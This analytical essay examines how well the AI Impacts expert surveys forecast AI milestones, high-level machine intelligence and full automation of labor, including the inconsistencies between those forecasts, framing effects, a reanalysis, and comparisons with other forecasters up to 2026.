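On the strict reading, AI reached almost exactly the share of tasks forecast in the two middle groups. On the lenient reading, it reached many more of them than expected. The forecasts were least accurate where respondents were most confident. AI did not reach the Angry Birds or StarCraft milestones, which respondents had given 90% and 70% chances, but it matched the best Putnam competition entrants six months before the deadline, which they had given a 5% chance.

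These answers have a Brier score of 0.25 on the strict reading and 0.31 on the lenient one, so they did no better than giving every milestone a 50% chance. Averaging them with the answers from the other form gives a score of 0.27 on both readings. Without the three confident mistakes, the fixed-years answers would score 0.20 on the strict reading.

These scores are worse than Levermore's 0.21, partly because the test has become harder. After five and a half years, most tasks had a low probability and most had not happened, which kept the average error down. After ten years, many probabilities were around 50%, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task happens.

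The close match in the total could also be partly luck, because the outcomes are not independent. Large language models achieved six of the 12 milestones on the strict count (the three kinds of question, the essay, the Python code and the translation), and the Putnam result also depended on them. If language models had taken five years longer to reach the same level, the strict count in mid-2026 would have been about five, and the forecasts would have looked far too optimistic.

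## What the respondents forecast for human-level AI and full automation

It is too early to judge the accuracy of the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), but they are inconsistent with each other.

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
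| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Number of answers (HLMI / FAOL) | 259 / 97 | 461 / 202 | 1,714 / 774 |

(Grace and colleagues also print 2136 for the 2016 FAOL date. The 122 years in the original paper lead to 2138, and 2136 probably comes from the rounded figure of 120 years in its abstract.)

The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT. The equivalent date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 explains little of this, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences differed from those who had published at the new venues by about three months on HLMI and six years on FAOL.

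In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, two years later than the 2016 respondents had.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Katja Grace described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from early 2026, still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, so 2047 and 2116 were the figures in general use at that point.

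### Why the gap is a problem

HLMI covers every task, and an occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so once HLMI exists, machines can also do every occupation. According to the LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Grace meant "task" to be broad enough to include whole occupations. FAOL therefore can't come later than HLMI, though it could come a little earlier, since some tasks may belong to no occupation.

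In all three surveys, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) is later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the 2023 curves and found that FAOL reaches a 20% chance in 2051, when HLMI is already above 50%. Anyone who held both views would think machines more likely to be able to do every task by 2051 than every job.

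AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no respondent had to hold both views (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). But it assigned them at random, and with groups of 1,714 and 774, their average opinions should be nearly the same. Something about the questions must have caused most of the difference between the forecasts.

The averaging method is not to blame either. The gap is just as plain in the median answers that Adamczewski lists from the 2023 data:

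| Question | Median for HLMI | Median for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

AI Impacts asked 282 people to assume that HLMI exists and estimate how likely machines were to then become "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answer was a 60% chance within thirty years. Machines that good would already have made every occupation automatable, which makes it harder to accept that the FAOL forecast reaches an even chance 69 years after the HLMI forecast does.

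### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions.

One is that only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science. A respondent who feared a war or a collapse would have to allow for it in the FAOL answer but not in the HLMI answer. For this to explain the whole gap, however, the fear would have to be very strong. If HLMI has at least a 50% chance by 2051 without a disruption, then

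chance of FAOL by 2051 ≥ 0.5 × chance of no disruption

With full automation of labor (FAOL) at 20%, the chance of no major disruption to science can be at most 40%. Respondents would therefore have to see at least a 60% chance of a serious setback to science by 2051, which is hard to believe because they mostly expected good outcomes from AI.

The other difference is that the FAOL group answered questions about specific occupations before forecasting when FAOL would arrive, while the HLMI group got no such questions before its forecast. The FAOL group first estimated when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be fully automated, and estimated when that would happen.

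The list could easily make the forecast dates later. Someone who has just estimated that the hardest job to automate will take 80 years can't consistently forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) in less than 80. The jobs respondents named most often in 2023 were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56), which means that many respondents chose work close to their own.

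If this is the cause, it is unclear which group was more mistaken. The list may have made the FAOL group dwell on difficult cases and become too pessimistic, or the HLMI group may have been too optimistic because nobody prompted them to look for difficult cases. AI Impacts could test the effect of the list by asking some people about FAOL without it, or about HLMI after it.

Respondents may also have misread FAOL as an economic event. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which people no longer have jobs, which would depend on laws, customers and investment as well as technology. The survey's instructions rule out this reading, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a research review, describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents filling in a sixteen-minute questionnaire could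 have made the same mistake.

AI Impacts says it tried to prevent misunderstandings by having test respondents talk through the questions and explain what they thought each one meant. The gap between the forecasts for human-level AI and full automation has still appeared in every survey.

### Years or probabilities

Forecasts for the same event vary greatly with how the question is framed. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years under the fixed-probabilities framing and within 34 years under the fixed-years framing. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, which correspond to about 2040 and 2057.

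The effect of framing on HLMI forecasts seems to have been smaller in 2016. A regression by Grace and colleagues implies that the fixed-probabilities framing shortened the expected wait by about 29%, after controlling for traits such as seniority and region. Region made a bigger difference. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

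The framing effect also appears for single occupations. Adamczewski shows that the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave retail sales a 50% chance of becoming automatable by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities framing, about 85% of respondents expected it to reach a 50% chance by then.

The surveys don't show why this happens. Respondents who are asked for the chances at 10, 20 and 40 years may take those dates as a hint that the event could reasonably take that long. There is also no outcome yet to show which framing gives better dates for HLMI. But the framing can't explain the fall from 2022 to 2023, because even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37.

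In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, rather than asking about HLMI. If someone has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the field covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the whole distance would take 25 years at that pace.

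The median projection from these answers was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only weakly, for two reasons. Human-level performance in most research areas is not the same as doing every task, and the calculation assumes a constant pace, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

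### HLMI before surgery and AI research

The 2023 dates contain another contradiction. The last six entries in the date-ordered chart by Grace and colleagues are:

1. publishable mathematical theorems
2. HLMI
3. a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem
4. surgeon
5. AI researcher
6. FAOL

On this list, machines can do every task before they can do a surgeon's job.

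The forecasts of 2050 for the mathematics problem and 2047 for HLMI could be consistent. HLMI only has to be better than human workers, who have not solved these problems in decades of trying, so a machine could be better than every mathematician and still need a few more years to find a proof. (AI solved such problems in 2026, without HLMI.) The forecasts for surgery and AI research are harder to reconcile with the one for HLMI, because people already do both for a living.

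This order can arise even if every respondent is consistent, because different people answered different questions. For example, an optimist might expect machines to replace surgeons in 15 years and HLMI to arrive in 20, while a skeptic expects surgeons to be replaced in 60 years and HLMI to arrive in 80. Both put surgery first, but if the survey asks only the optimist about HLMI and only the skeptic about surgery, the results show HLMI in 20 years and surgery in 60.

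With hundreds of people in each group, though, optimists and skeptics should be spread almost evenly. If everyone thinks the automation of surgery is at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, the averages over similar groups will also put surgery first. The choice of people seems to matter little, since respondents from the old and new venues differed by less than half a year in their forecasts for HLMI and for the automation of surgeons and AI researchers.

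A better explanation is that the order mixes answers from two groups. The dates for surgeons, AI researchers and FAOL all come from the group that was asked about occupations, and within that group the order makes sense. The HLMI date comes from the other group. Whatever makes the FAOL date so late probably affects the dates for single occupations too, perhaps because a named job makes people think of specific obstacles, such as nervous patients and lawsuits in the case of surgeons, and "every task" doesn't.

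The 2016 forecasts had only part of this problem. Respondents expected surgery to be automated in 2053, eight years before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they expected AI research to be automated decades after HLMI.

### The four occupations

The 2016 paper gives overall dates for three of the occupations but only regional figures for AI researchers. The limits for 2023 again come from the order of the items in the chart.

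| Occupation | 2016 aggregate | 2023 aggregate | Change in wait from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | 2035–2040 | almost none |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 2031–2035 | 3.5 years shorter |
| Surgeon | 2053 | after 2053 | 6 years shorter |
| AI researcher | 2096–2140, depending on region | after surgeon, before 2116 | 22 years shorter |

The last column uses trimmed averages, which leave out the most extreme answers, and covers only the fixed-probabilities framing.

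In 2016, respondents expected truck driving to be the first of the four occupations to be fully automated. In 2023, respondents forecast a date at least eight years later and expected retail sales to be automated first. Developers of self-driving vehicles missed many of their own targets between the two surveys, which may be why the forecast changed.

In spring 2025, the company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software still did the driving. The company Kodiak also had driverless trucks hauling sand on private roads in the oil fields of West Texas.

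At the start of 2026, driverless truck services covered only a small part of a truck driver's job. Drivers also handle snow, crowded city streets, loading docks and breakdowns, so adding more highway routes would not be enough to meet the survey's definition. The definition also requires "unaided" machines, and the companies running these services keep remote staff who can advise a truck that gets stuck. The date forecast in the 2016 survey is still about a year away, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong, but a lot of work remains.

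The forecast for automating the work of AI researchers changed the most. In all three surveys, respondents expected their own profession to be automated long after truck driving, but AI Impacts reports that the forecast date moved about 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Respondents may also have found the question uncomfortable or difficult. About 10% of those who saw it in the fixed-probabilities framing did not answer, the highest share for any question in the main part of the survey.

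### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In December 2024, AI Impacts announced a new analysis of the 2023 data in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Adamczewski carried out the analysis and made four changes.

The most important step was to treat the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as two wordings of one question and combine the answers. More people had answered about HLMI, so the FAOL answers were resampled to give both equal weight.

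He also replaced the mean of the respondents' curves with the median. Suppose that three people give an event a 0%, a 10% and a 95% chance by 2060. The mean is 35%, which is nobody's opinion, and the median is 10%. This matters most for FAOL, where opinion is split. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves are close to zero, many others are close to 100%, and few lie in between. (Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. The mean wait for an even chance of FAOL is 784,000 years, because it counts every "never" as 100 million years.)

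Adamczewski's third change was to replace the gamma curves, which can't always pass through all three of a respondent's points, with more flexible curves that do. The original method also measures the misfit in percentage points, which hides some serious errors. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The difference is only about ten percentage points, but it cuts the chance that the event takes longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. The combined forecast hardly changed with the new curves, since most of the original fits were acceptable.

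Finally, Adamczewski showed how much respondents disagree. The narrow band around the average in the original charts represents uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinion. His band covers the middle half of respondents.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

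(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116.)

The even-chance date is 26 years later than the familiar 2047. Nearly all of the difference comes from combining the HLMI and FAOL questions. Adamczewski found that his other changes barely affect the 50% years when the two are kept separate. Using the median matters more at the ends of the forecast, where it makes the group look more certain than it is. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%, and a quarter gave chances below that range.

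Adamczewski's main argument for combining the questions is that readers will remember one number whatever the survey team publishes. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. So most readers never learn that respondents gave a date about 70 years later when asked an almost identical question.

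Combining the answers into a single figure corrects that bias but doesn't remove the contradiction between them. If respondents misread FAOL as a question about adoption, their answers describe a different event, and including them makes the forecast for human-level AI worse. If the HLMI group failed to think about difficult jobs, 2073 may still be earlier than the date researchers would give after more thought. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows which group understood the question better. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

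Adamczewski writes that AI Impacts plans to use his code for later surveys. If it also adopts his preferred settings, a new headline date could differ from 2047 by decades even if no researcher had changed their mind. A fair comparison would require processing the old and new answers in the same way.

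## Whether early milestones mean earlier human-level AI

Some writers take the milestones as a sign that human-level AI will come earlier than the surveys suggest. Their argument has three steps:

1. Respondents expected many tasks to take AI longer than they did.
2. The habits behind those errors also shaped the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).
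3. The dates for HLMI and FAOL are therefore probably too late as well.

In a March 2025 article, Benjamin Todd reported that the surveyed researchers gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047, but found their dates for particular tasks inconsistent. Todd also thought the researchers had been too pessimistic in general, citing simple Python code as the main example, and expected their timelines to shorten again in the next survey.

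Ajeya Cotra made a narrower claim in a 2023 post for Planned Obsolescence, drafted with Kelsey Piper. She called the 2022 respondents "in some cases strikingly conservative" and predicted that many experts would soon be surprised again, mainly because she expected spending on AI training to grow faster than forecasters did. Experts and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100–180 million, while Cotra thought one would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. She did not extend the argument to the dates for HLMI.

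Early milestones are stronger evidence for earlier HLMI if the forecasts were too late because forecasters underestimated spending on large models. That mistake would probably make their dates too late for everything those models make possible, including HLMI. The evidence is weaker if the forecasts were too late because forecasters prefer round numbers, since a round number can be too low as easily as too high.

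The argument also depends on a link between errors about tasks and errors about HLMI. AI Impacts could test for this link by checking whether the respondents who gave dates that were too late for their tasks also gave the latest dates for HLMI. Nobody seems to have published such a check.

The closest evidence comes from a different group. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals and others who follow the field, forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and Epoch AI found that their forecasts for 2025 were about as accurate as those of the half who expected it later. Near-term accuracy in this group therefore gave no reason to trust one half's HLMI dates over the other's, though one year is a short test.

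### Halving the waits

The simplest correction divides every wait by the same number. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an even chance within 24 years and FAOL within 93. If they overestimated both waits by a factor of two, the corrected dates are

HLMI: 2023 + 24/2 = 2035

FAOL: 2023 + 93/2 ≈ 2070

The same calculation works for the earlier surveys.

| Survey | HLMI, as given | HLMI, wait halved | FAOL, as given | FAOL, wait halved |
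|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2039 | 2138 | 2077 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2041 | 2164 | 2093 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2035 | 2116 | 2070 |

Halving the waits forecast in the 2023 survey moves HLMI 12 years earlier but leaves FAOL 35 years after HLMI. The corrected FAOL date is 23 years later than the uncorrected HLMI date, so the choice of question matters more than the correction. Adamczewski's compromise between the two questions was 2073, and halving that wait gives 2048, almost exactly the HLMI date that most articles quote.

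The corrected HLMI date of 2035 depends on the factor of two, which is only an example. A factor of 1.5 would give 2039, and a factor of 3 would give 2031. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s in early 2026. This similarity may make 2035 look more believable than it should.

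Adjusting the 2023 forecasts by a factor taken from the older surveys might also correct the same mistake twice, because respondents in 2023 had already seen ChatGPT and brought their dates forward.

Individual forecasters can also learn from their errors. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt expected slow progress on MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Superforecasters were a little more optimistic and predicted a best score of about 13% by June 2022, but the best score was 50%. Steinhardt then made new forecasts for July 2023, and Planned Obsolescence reports that the result for MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his predictions, close to the middle. Doubling the speed of progress in those forecasts would have made them less accurate.

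### A factor from the finished tasks

A better factor might come from the ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait for each milestone reached. The history essay took 6.8 years instead of 9.6, a ratio of 0.70, and the Putnam competition took 9.5 years instead of 33.8, a ratio of 0.28.

Eleven of the tasks that AI has clearly achieved have an aggregate forecast from 2016. The median ratio of actual to forecast time for these tasks is about 0.73. Applying that ratio to the 2023 survey's forecast for HLMI would move it from 2047 to about 2041, a much smaller correction than halving the forecast time.

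Even this ratio is biased, because it leaves out late tasks. Six tasks have passed their aggregate dates without any serious claim that AI can do them, so their ratios will be above 1 whenever AI reaches them. Including them raises the median to about 0.84 and puts HLMI in 2043. Another 14 tasks are disputed or not yet due and could raise or lower the median.

The bias is worst for distant forecasts. Any task on the 2016 list that AI has finished took at most ten and a half years. If respondents expected such a task to take over 21 years, the ratio of actual to forecast time must be below one half, however good the forecasts were as a group.

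With the 2023 survey, which is only three years old, the same mistake gives absurd results. Respondents expected a long-standing open problem in mathematics to take 27 years, and it took three. Applying that ratio to HLMI gives

24 × 3/27 ≈ 2.7 years

or the summer of 2026, which passed without HLMI.

### The slowest task

The main objection to the argument is that HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it arrives only when they can do the last one, however early they can do the others.

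Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and forecasters expect AI to master each of them in ten years. Nine take only five years, and the last takes 20. AI therefore can't do the whole job until year 20, ten years later than forecast. But the average wait per task is only 6.5 years, which makes the forecasters look much too cautious. Anyone who corrected the ten-year forecast for the whole job by the same proportion would wrongly expect AI to do it after 6.5 years.

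A date for "every task" should also be later than the dates for the separate tasks, even if those are all accurate. If each of the ten tasks has an even chance of being done by year ten, and the tasks are independent, the chance that all ten are done by then is

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

One advance in AI can help with many real tasks, so the tasks are not independent and the true chance would be higher. It would still be well below 50% unless AI nearly always achieved the tasks together.

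In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that "every task" is a very demanding standard that includes physical as well as intellectual work. Progress on household robots is among the slowest on the milestone list. If machines still take more than four times as long as a shop assistant to fold a shirt, HLMI has not been reached, even if they can prove many theorems. Angry Birds is a less serious obstacle, because a lab that had otherwise built HLMI could probably deal with the game quickly.

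Cost is another hurdle, because AI may have reached some milestones at a price too high for HLMI.

The objection would matter less if respondents had known which tasks would be slowest and allowed for them, but the 2016 forecasts suggest that they didn't. They expected research mathematics to take almost as long as HLMI and robots to fold laundry within six years. Mathematics may have been the obstacle they had in mind when they dated HLMI, and it has mostly gone. Robots' limited dexterity could now delay HLMI instead, so the date of 2061 might still turn out to be about right even though respondents misjudged which tasks would take longest.

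### If AI speeds up research

The usual reply is that progress on some tasks can speed up progress on others. If AI can take over AI research before it can fold laundry well, it may find better ways to train robots, and AI could then master the slow tasks sooner than their past progress suggests.

In the example with ten tasks, nine are done by year five and the last needs another 15 years at the old pace. Suppose that AI then makes research k times faster, but that only a share s of the remaining work benefits. The time left is

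15 × (1 − s + s/k) years

| Speed of research | Last task done if all the work speeds up | Last task done if half the work speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Year 20 | Year 20 |
| 3 times faster | Year 10 | Year 15 |
| 10 times faster | Year 6.5 | Year 13.25 |

If all the work speeds up, a threefold speedup is enough to bring the last task back to its original date. If only half the work speeds up, even infinitely fast research on that half could not finish the task before the middle of year 12. For robots, the part that is hard to speed up includes building hardware, collecting data from real movements and testing machines in people's homes. Better simulations would reduce that part, but nobody knows by how much.

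Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely a version of this argument was to be broadly correct. In that version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in 2023 was "about even chance".

That answer concerns what would follow once AI does nearly all research, so it doesn't give a 50% chance that such a loop will begin by any particular date. The survey's forecast date for automating AI researchers is later than its date for HLMI, so the HLMI forecast probably includes very little speed-up of this kind, unless that order only reflects how the questions were asked. Anyone who expects AI research to be automated much earlier has a good reason to expect HLMI earlier too, regardless of how accurate the task forecasts were.

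Other forecasters have given lower odds for a similar event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% in a scenario where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This figure is presumably for the superforecasters, since the specialists started above it. Fitting six years of progress into two would triple the pace, which is a far smaller jump than the one in the survey's question.

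The same report lists reasons why research may not speed up as much as tests of AI suggest. Researchers have to work with unclear goals, and it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

Opinion has shifted since then. In November 2026, Croxton reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, and described AI's effect on research as a possible "runaway loop". AI has made some research faster, but agents still failed at open-ended studies in the tests that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI ran in 2026. A loop that still needs people to choose the questions and judge the results would speed up the slow tasks much less than one that runs without them.

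### Forecasts that look decades ahead

Most of the milestones are poor guides to the accuracy of the forecast for high-level machine intelligence, because respondents expected them within about ten years. People could be good at predicting the next few years and bad at predicting the 2050s, or the reverse.

The mathematics tasks, which respondents placed decades away, are a better comparison. AI reached the Putnam and open-problem milestones about 24 years early.

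Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in about 2054. AI solved one less than two years after the survey. The 2024 estimate was also four years later than the 2023 one, if the two figures are comparable, so Todd's expectation that the researchers' dates would keep getting shorter seems to have been wrong for this task.

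This is the strongest evidence that the HLMI date is too late, because these forecasts looked as far ahead as the HLMI forecast and came from the same kind of people. But it is one-sided, because a forecast of 2050 can be shown to be too late as soon as the milestone is reached, but can't be shown to be too early until after 2050. The 2016 survey gave a similar date for the bestseller milestone, which could still come on time or late.

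The 2016 respondents' fixed-years answers implied about 0.2 expected successes among the four tasks they thought least likely by mid-2026, and AI had clearly achieved one, the Putnam milestone. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the chance of at least one success would be at most about 20%, so this result is unusual but not extraordinary. The open-problem milestone is harder to explain as bad luck, and the publishable-theorems milestone would be too if the October 2026 results count. But all three are in mathematics and depend on closely related systems, so they are not independent tests of how well researchers forecast.

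One part of the HLMI forecast has also come due. The 2016 aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, and that year passed without it. This is what a sound forecast would lead people to expect nine times out of ten, so it says very little about the respondents' accuracy. It counts more against someone who was much bolder. A forecaster who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2025 thought its absence only 50% likely, compared with 90% for the respondents, so the outcome favors the respondents by a factor of

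0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8

If a survey gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by some date and that date passes without it, the result favors a skeptic who gave a 1% chance by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). The 2023 survey's 10% date is 2027, so if that year passes without HLMI, it will be only weak evidence against the survey's forecast.

### Correcting in one direction

In his 2023 essay, Alexander warned against admitting that a forecast is unreliable and then assuming it can be wrong in only one direction. For example, someone who expects AI to take a long time says that forecasters fall for hype, so the true date must be later, while someone who expects it soon says that forecasters underestimate new technology, so it must be earlier.

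A single milestone can be used to argue for either an earlier or a later HLMI date. If the Putnam ratio of 0.28 applied to the 2023 forecast, HLMI would arrive in about 2030. Laundry has already taken almost 1.9 times as long as respondents expected, and that ratio would put HLMI in 2068 or later.

Alexander concluded that people should plan for AI that can do anything humans can do to arrive 10 to 40 years after 2023, with a wide margin of error on both sides. He argued that forecasters already try to allow for their biases, so a reader who changes the forecasters' date replaces the judgment of hundreds of people with a guess made on the spot.

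That is less convincing for these surveys than for forecasters who spend days on a question. Respondents had about 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire, and they gave HLMI and FAOL dates that cannot both be right. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that there "seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. Alexander also wrote before the results in mathematics, which provide a measured error in the forecasts. That is a better reason to adjust a date than a general suspicion of hype or caution.

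But his warning still applies to the size of the adjustment and the evidence for it. Across the whole 2016 list, respondents were about right on how many tasks AI would reach in ten years. Someone who moves the HLMI forecast earlier because of mathematics should also consider moving it later because of robots, and should widen the range of plausible dates in both directions.

### Other forecasters

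If a different group had a much better forecasting record, its dates might deserve more trust than the survey's. The 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 predicted benchmark results well but were less accurate about effects outside the lab.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
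| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

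The forecasters were too optimistic about one benchmark, too cautious about two and almost exactly right about the others. Many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in the year, but it grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI found this error the most striking, because these forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

Forecasts leaned more consistently toward caution in Todd's comparison, which covers the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader could have done well by expecting whatever company leaders predicted for the next six months to happen in six to 18 months.

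Todd's own forecasts varied in accuracy. In August 2025, Todd predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Todd's forecast of 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro was also much too low, since models passed 50% a year early. The outcomes of the other three formal forecasts seemed likely to fall within Todd's stated ranges. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

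Todd blames part of the error on choosing a pace between the slow progress before 2024 and the faster progress after it, whereas the faster pace continued. This explanation is useful because it can be checked against later data. It doesn't justify dividing every long forecast by a fixed number, since progress could slow again or speed up further.

Some forecasters have had to correct in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, these events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. According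 to Todd, events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace by October 2026, so even this correction may have been too large.

The AI Futures Project's method resembles halving the survey's forecast waiting times, but it has a firmer basis because its scenario has measurable steps. The team can compare the actual pace of progress with the scenario's and then consider whether that pace will last. The AI Impacts surveys give a date for HLMI and separate dates for tasks, but they don't show how much each task contributes to HLMI.

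Forecasts of human-level AI have changed a great deal, even without a clear record of success or failure. In 2020, Cotra built a detailed model based on the computing power of the human brain, which gave a date of 2052. Two years later, she had moved her own estimate to 2040. Alexander describes how forecasters on Metaculus cut about 20 years from their forecast for a fairly easy form of general AI after GPT-3 appeared, added about 15 years back, and then shortened the forecast again in spring 2022. Their average could not have been accurate the whole time.

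More recent dates are closer to the survey's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) made in April and May 2026. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI was also 2047.

The match is misleading, because the panel was dating something different:

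| | HLMI | AGI, as the panel defined it |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, including physical ones | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th percentile of professionals |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labor |
| Availability | Feasible | On sale, with most of the panel agreeing that it exists |

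The panel's AGI would not need to do physical tasks such as folding laundry or wiring a house, and it could cost more than a person. Both allowances make it much easier to reach, although requiring a product on sale and a majority verdict could add some delay. On balance, the panel's AGI looks easier to achieve than HLMI, so the panel was probably more cautious in 2026 than the survey's respondents were in 2023.

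Its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. With that included, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2065. A straight line between the two dates puts an overall even chance at around 2057.

The panel underestimated progress on at least one near-term measure. It expected AI to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but a model passed three hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed. If early milestones mean earlier AGI, the panel's AGI date should be earlier too. But passing three hours on software tasks is a small part of what the panel's definition of AGI requires, and the date would still depend on the occupation that takes AI the longest to master.
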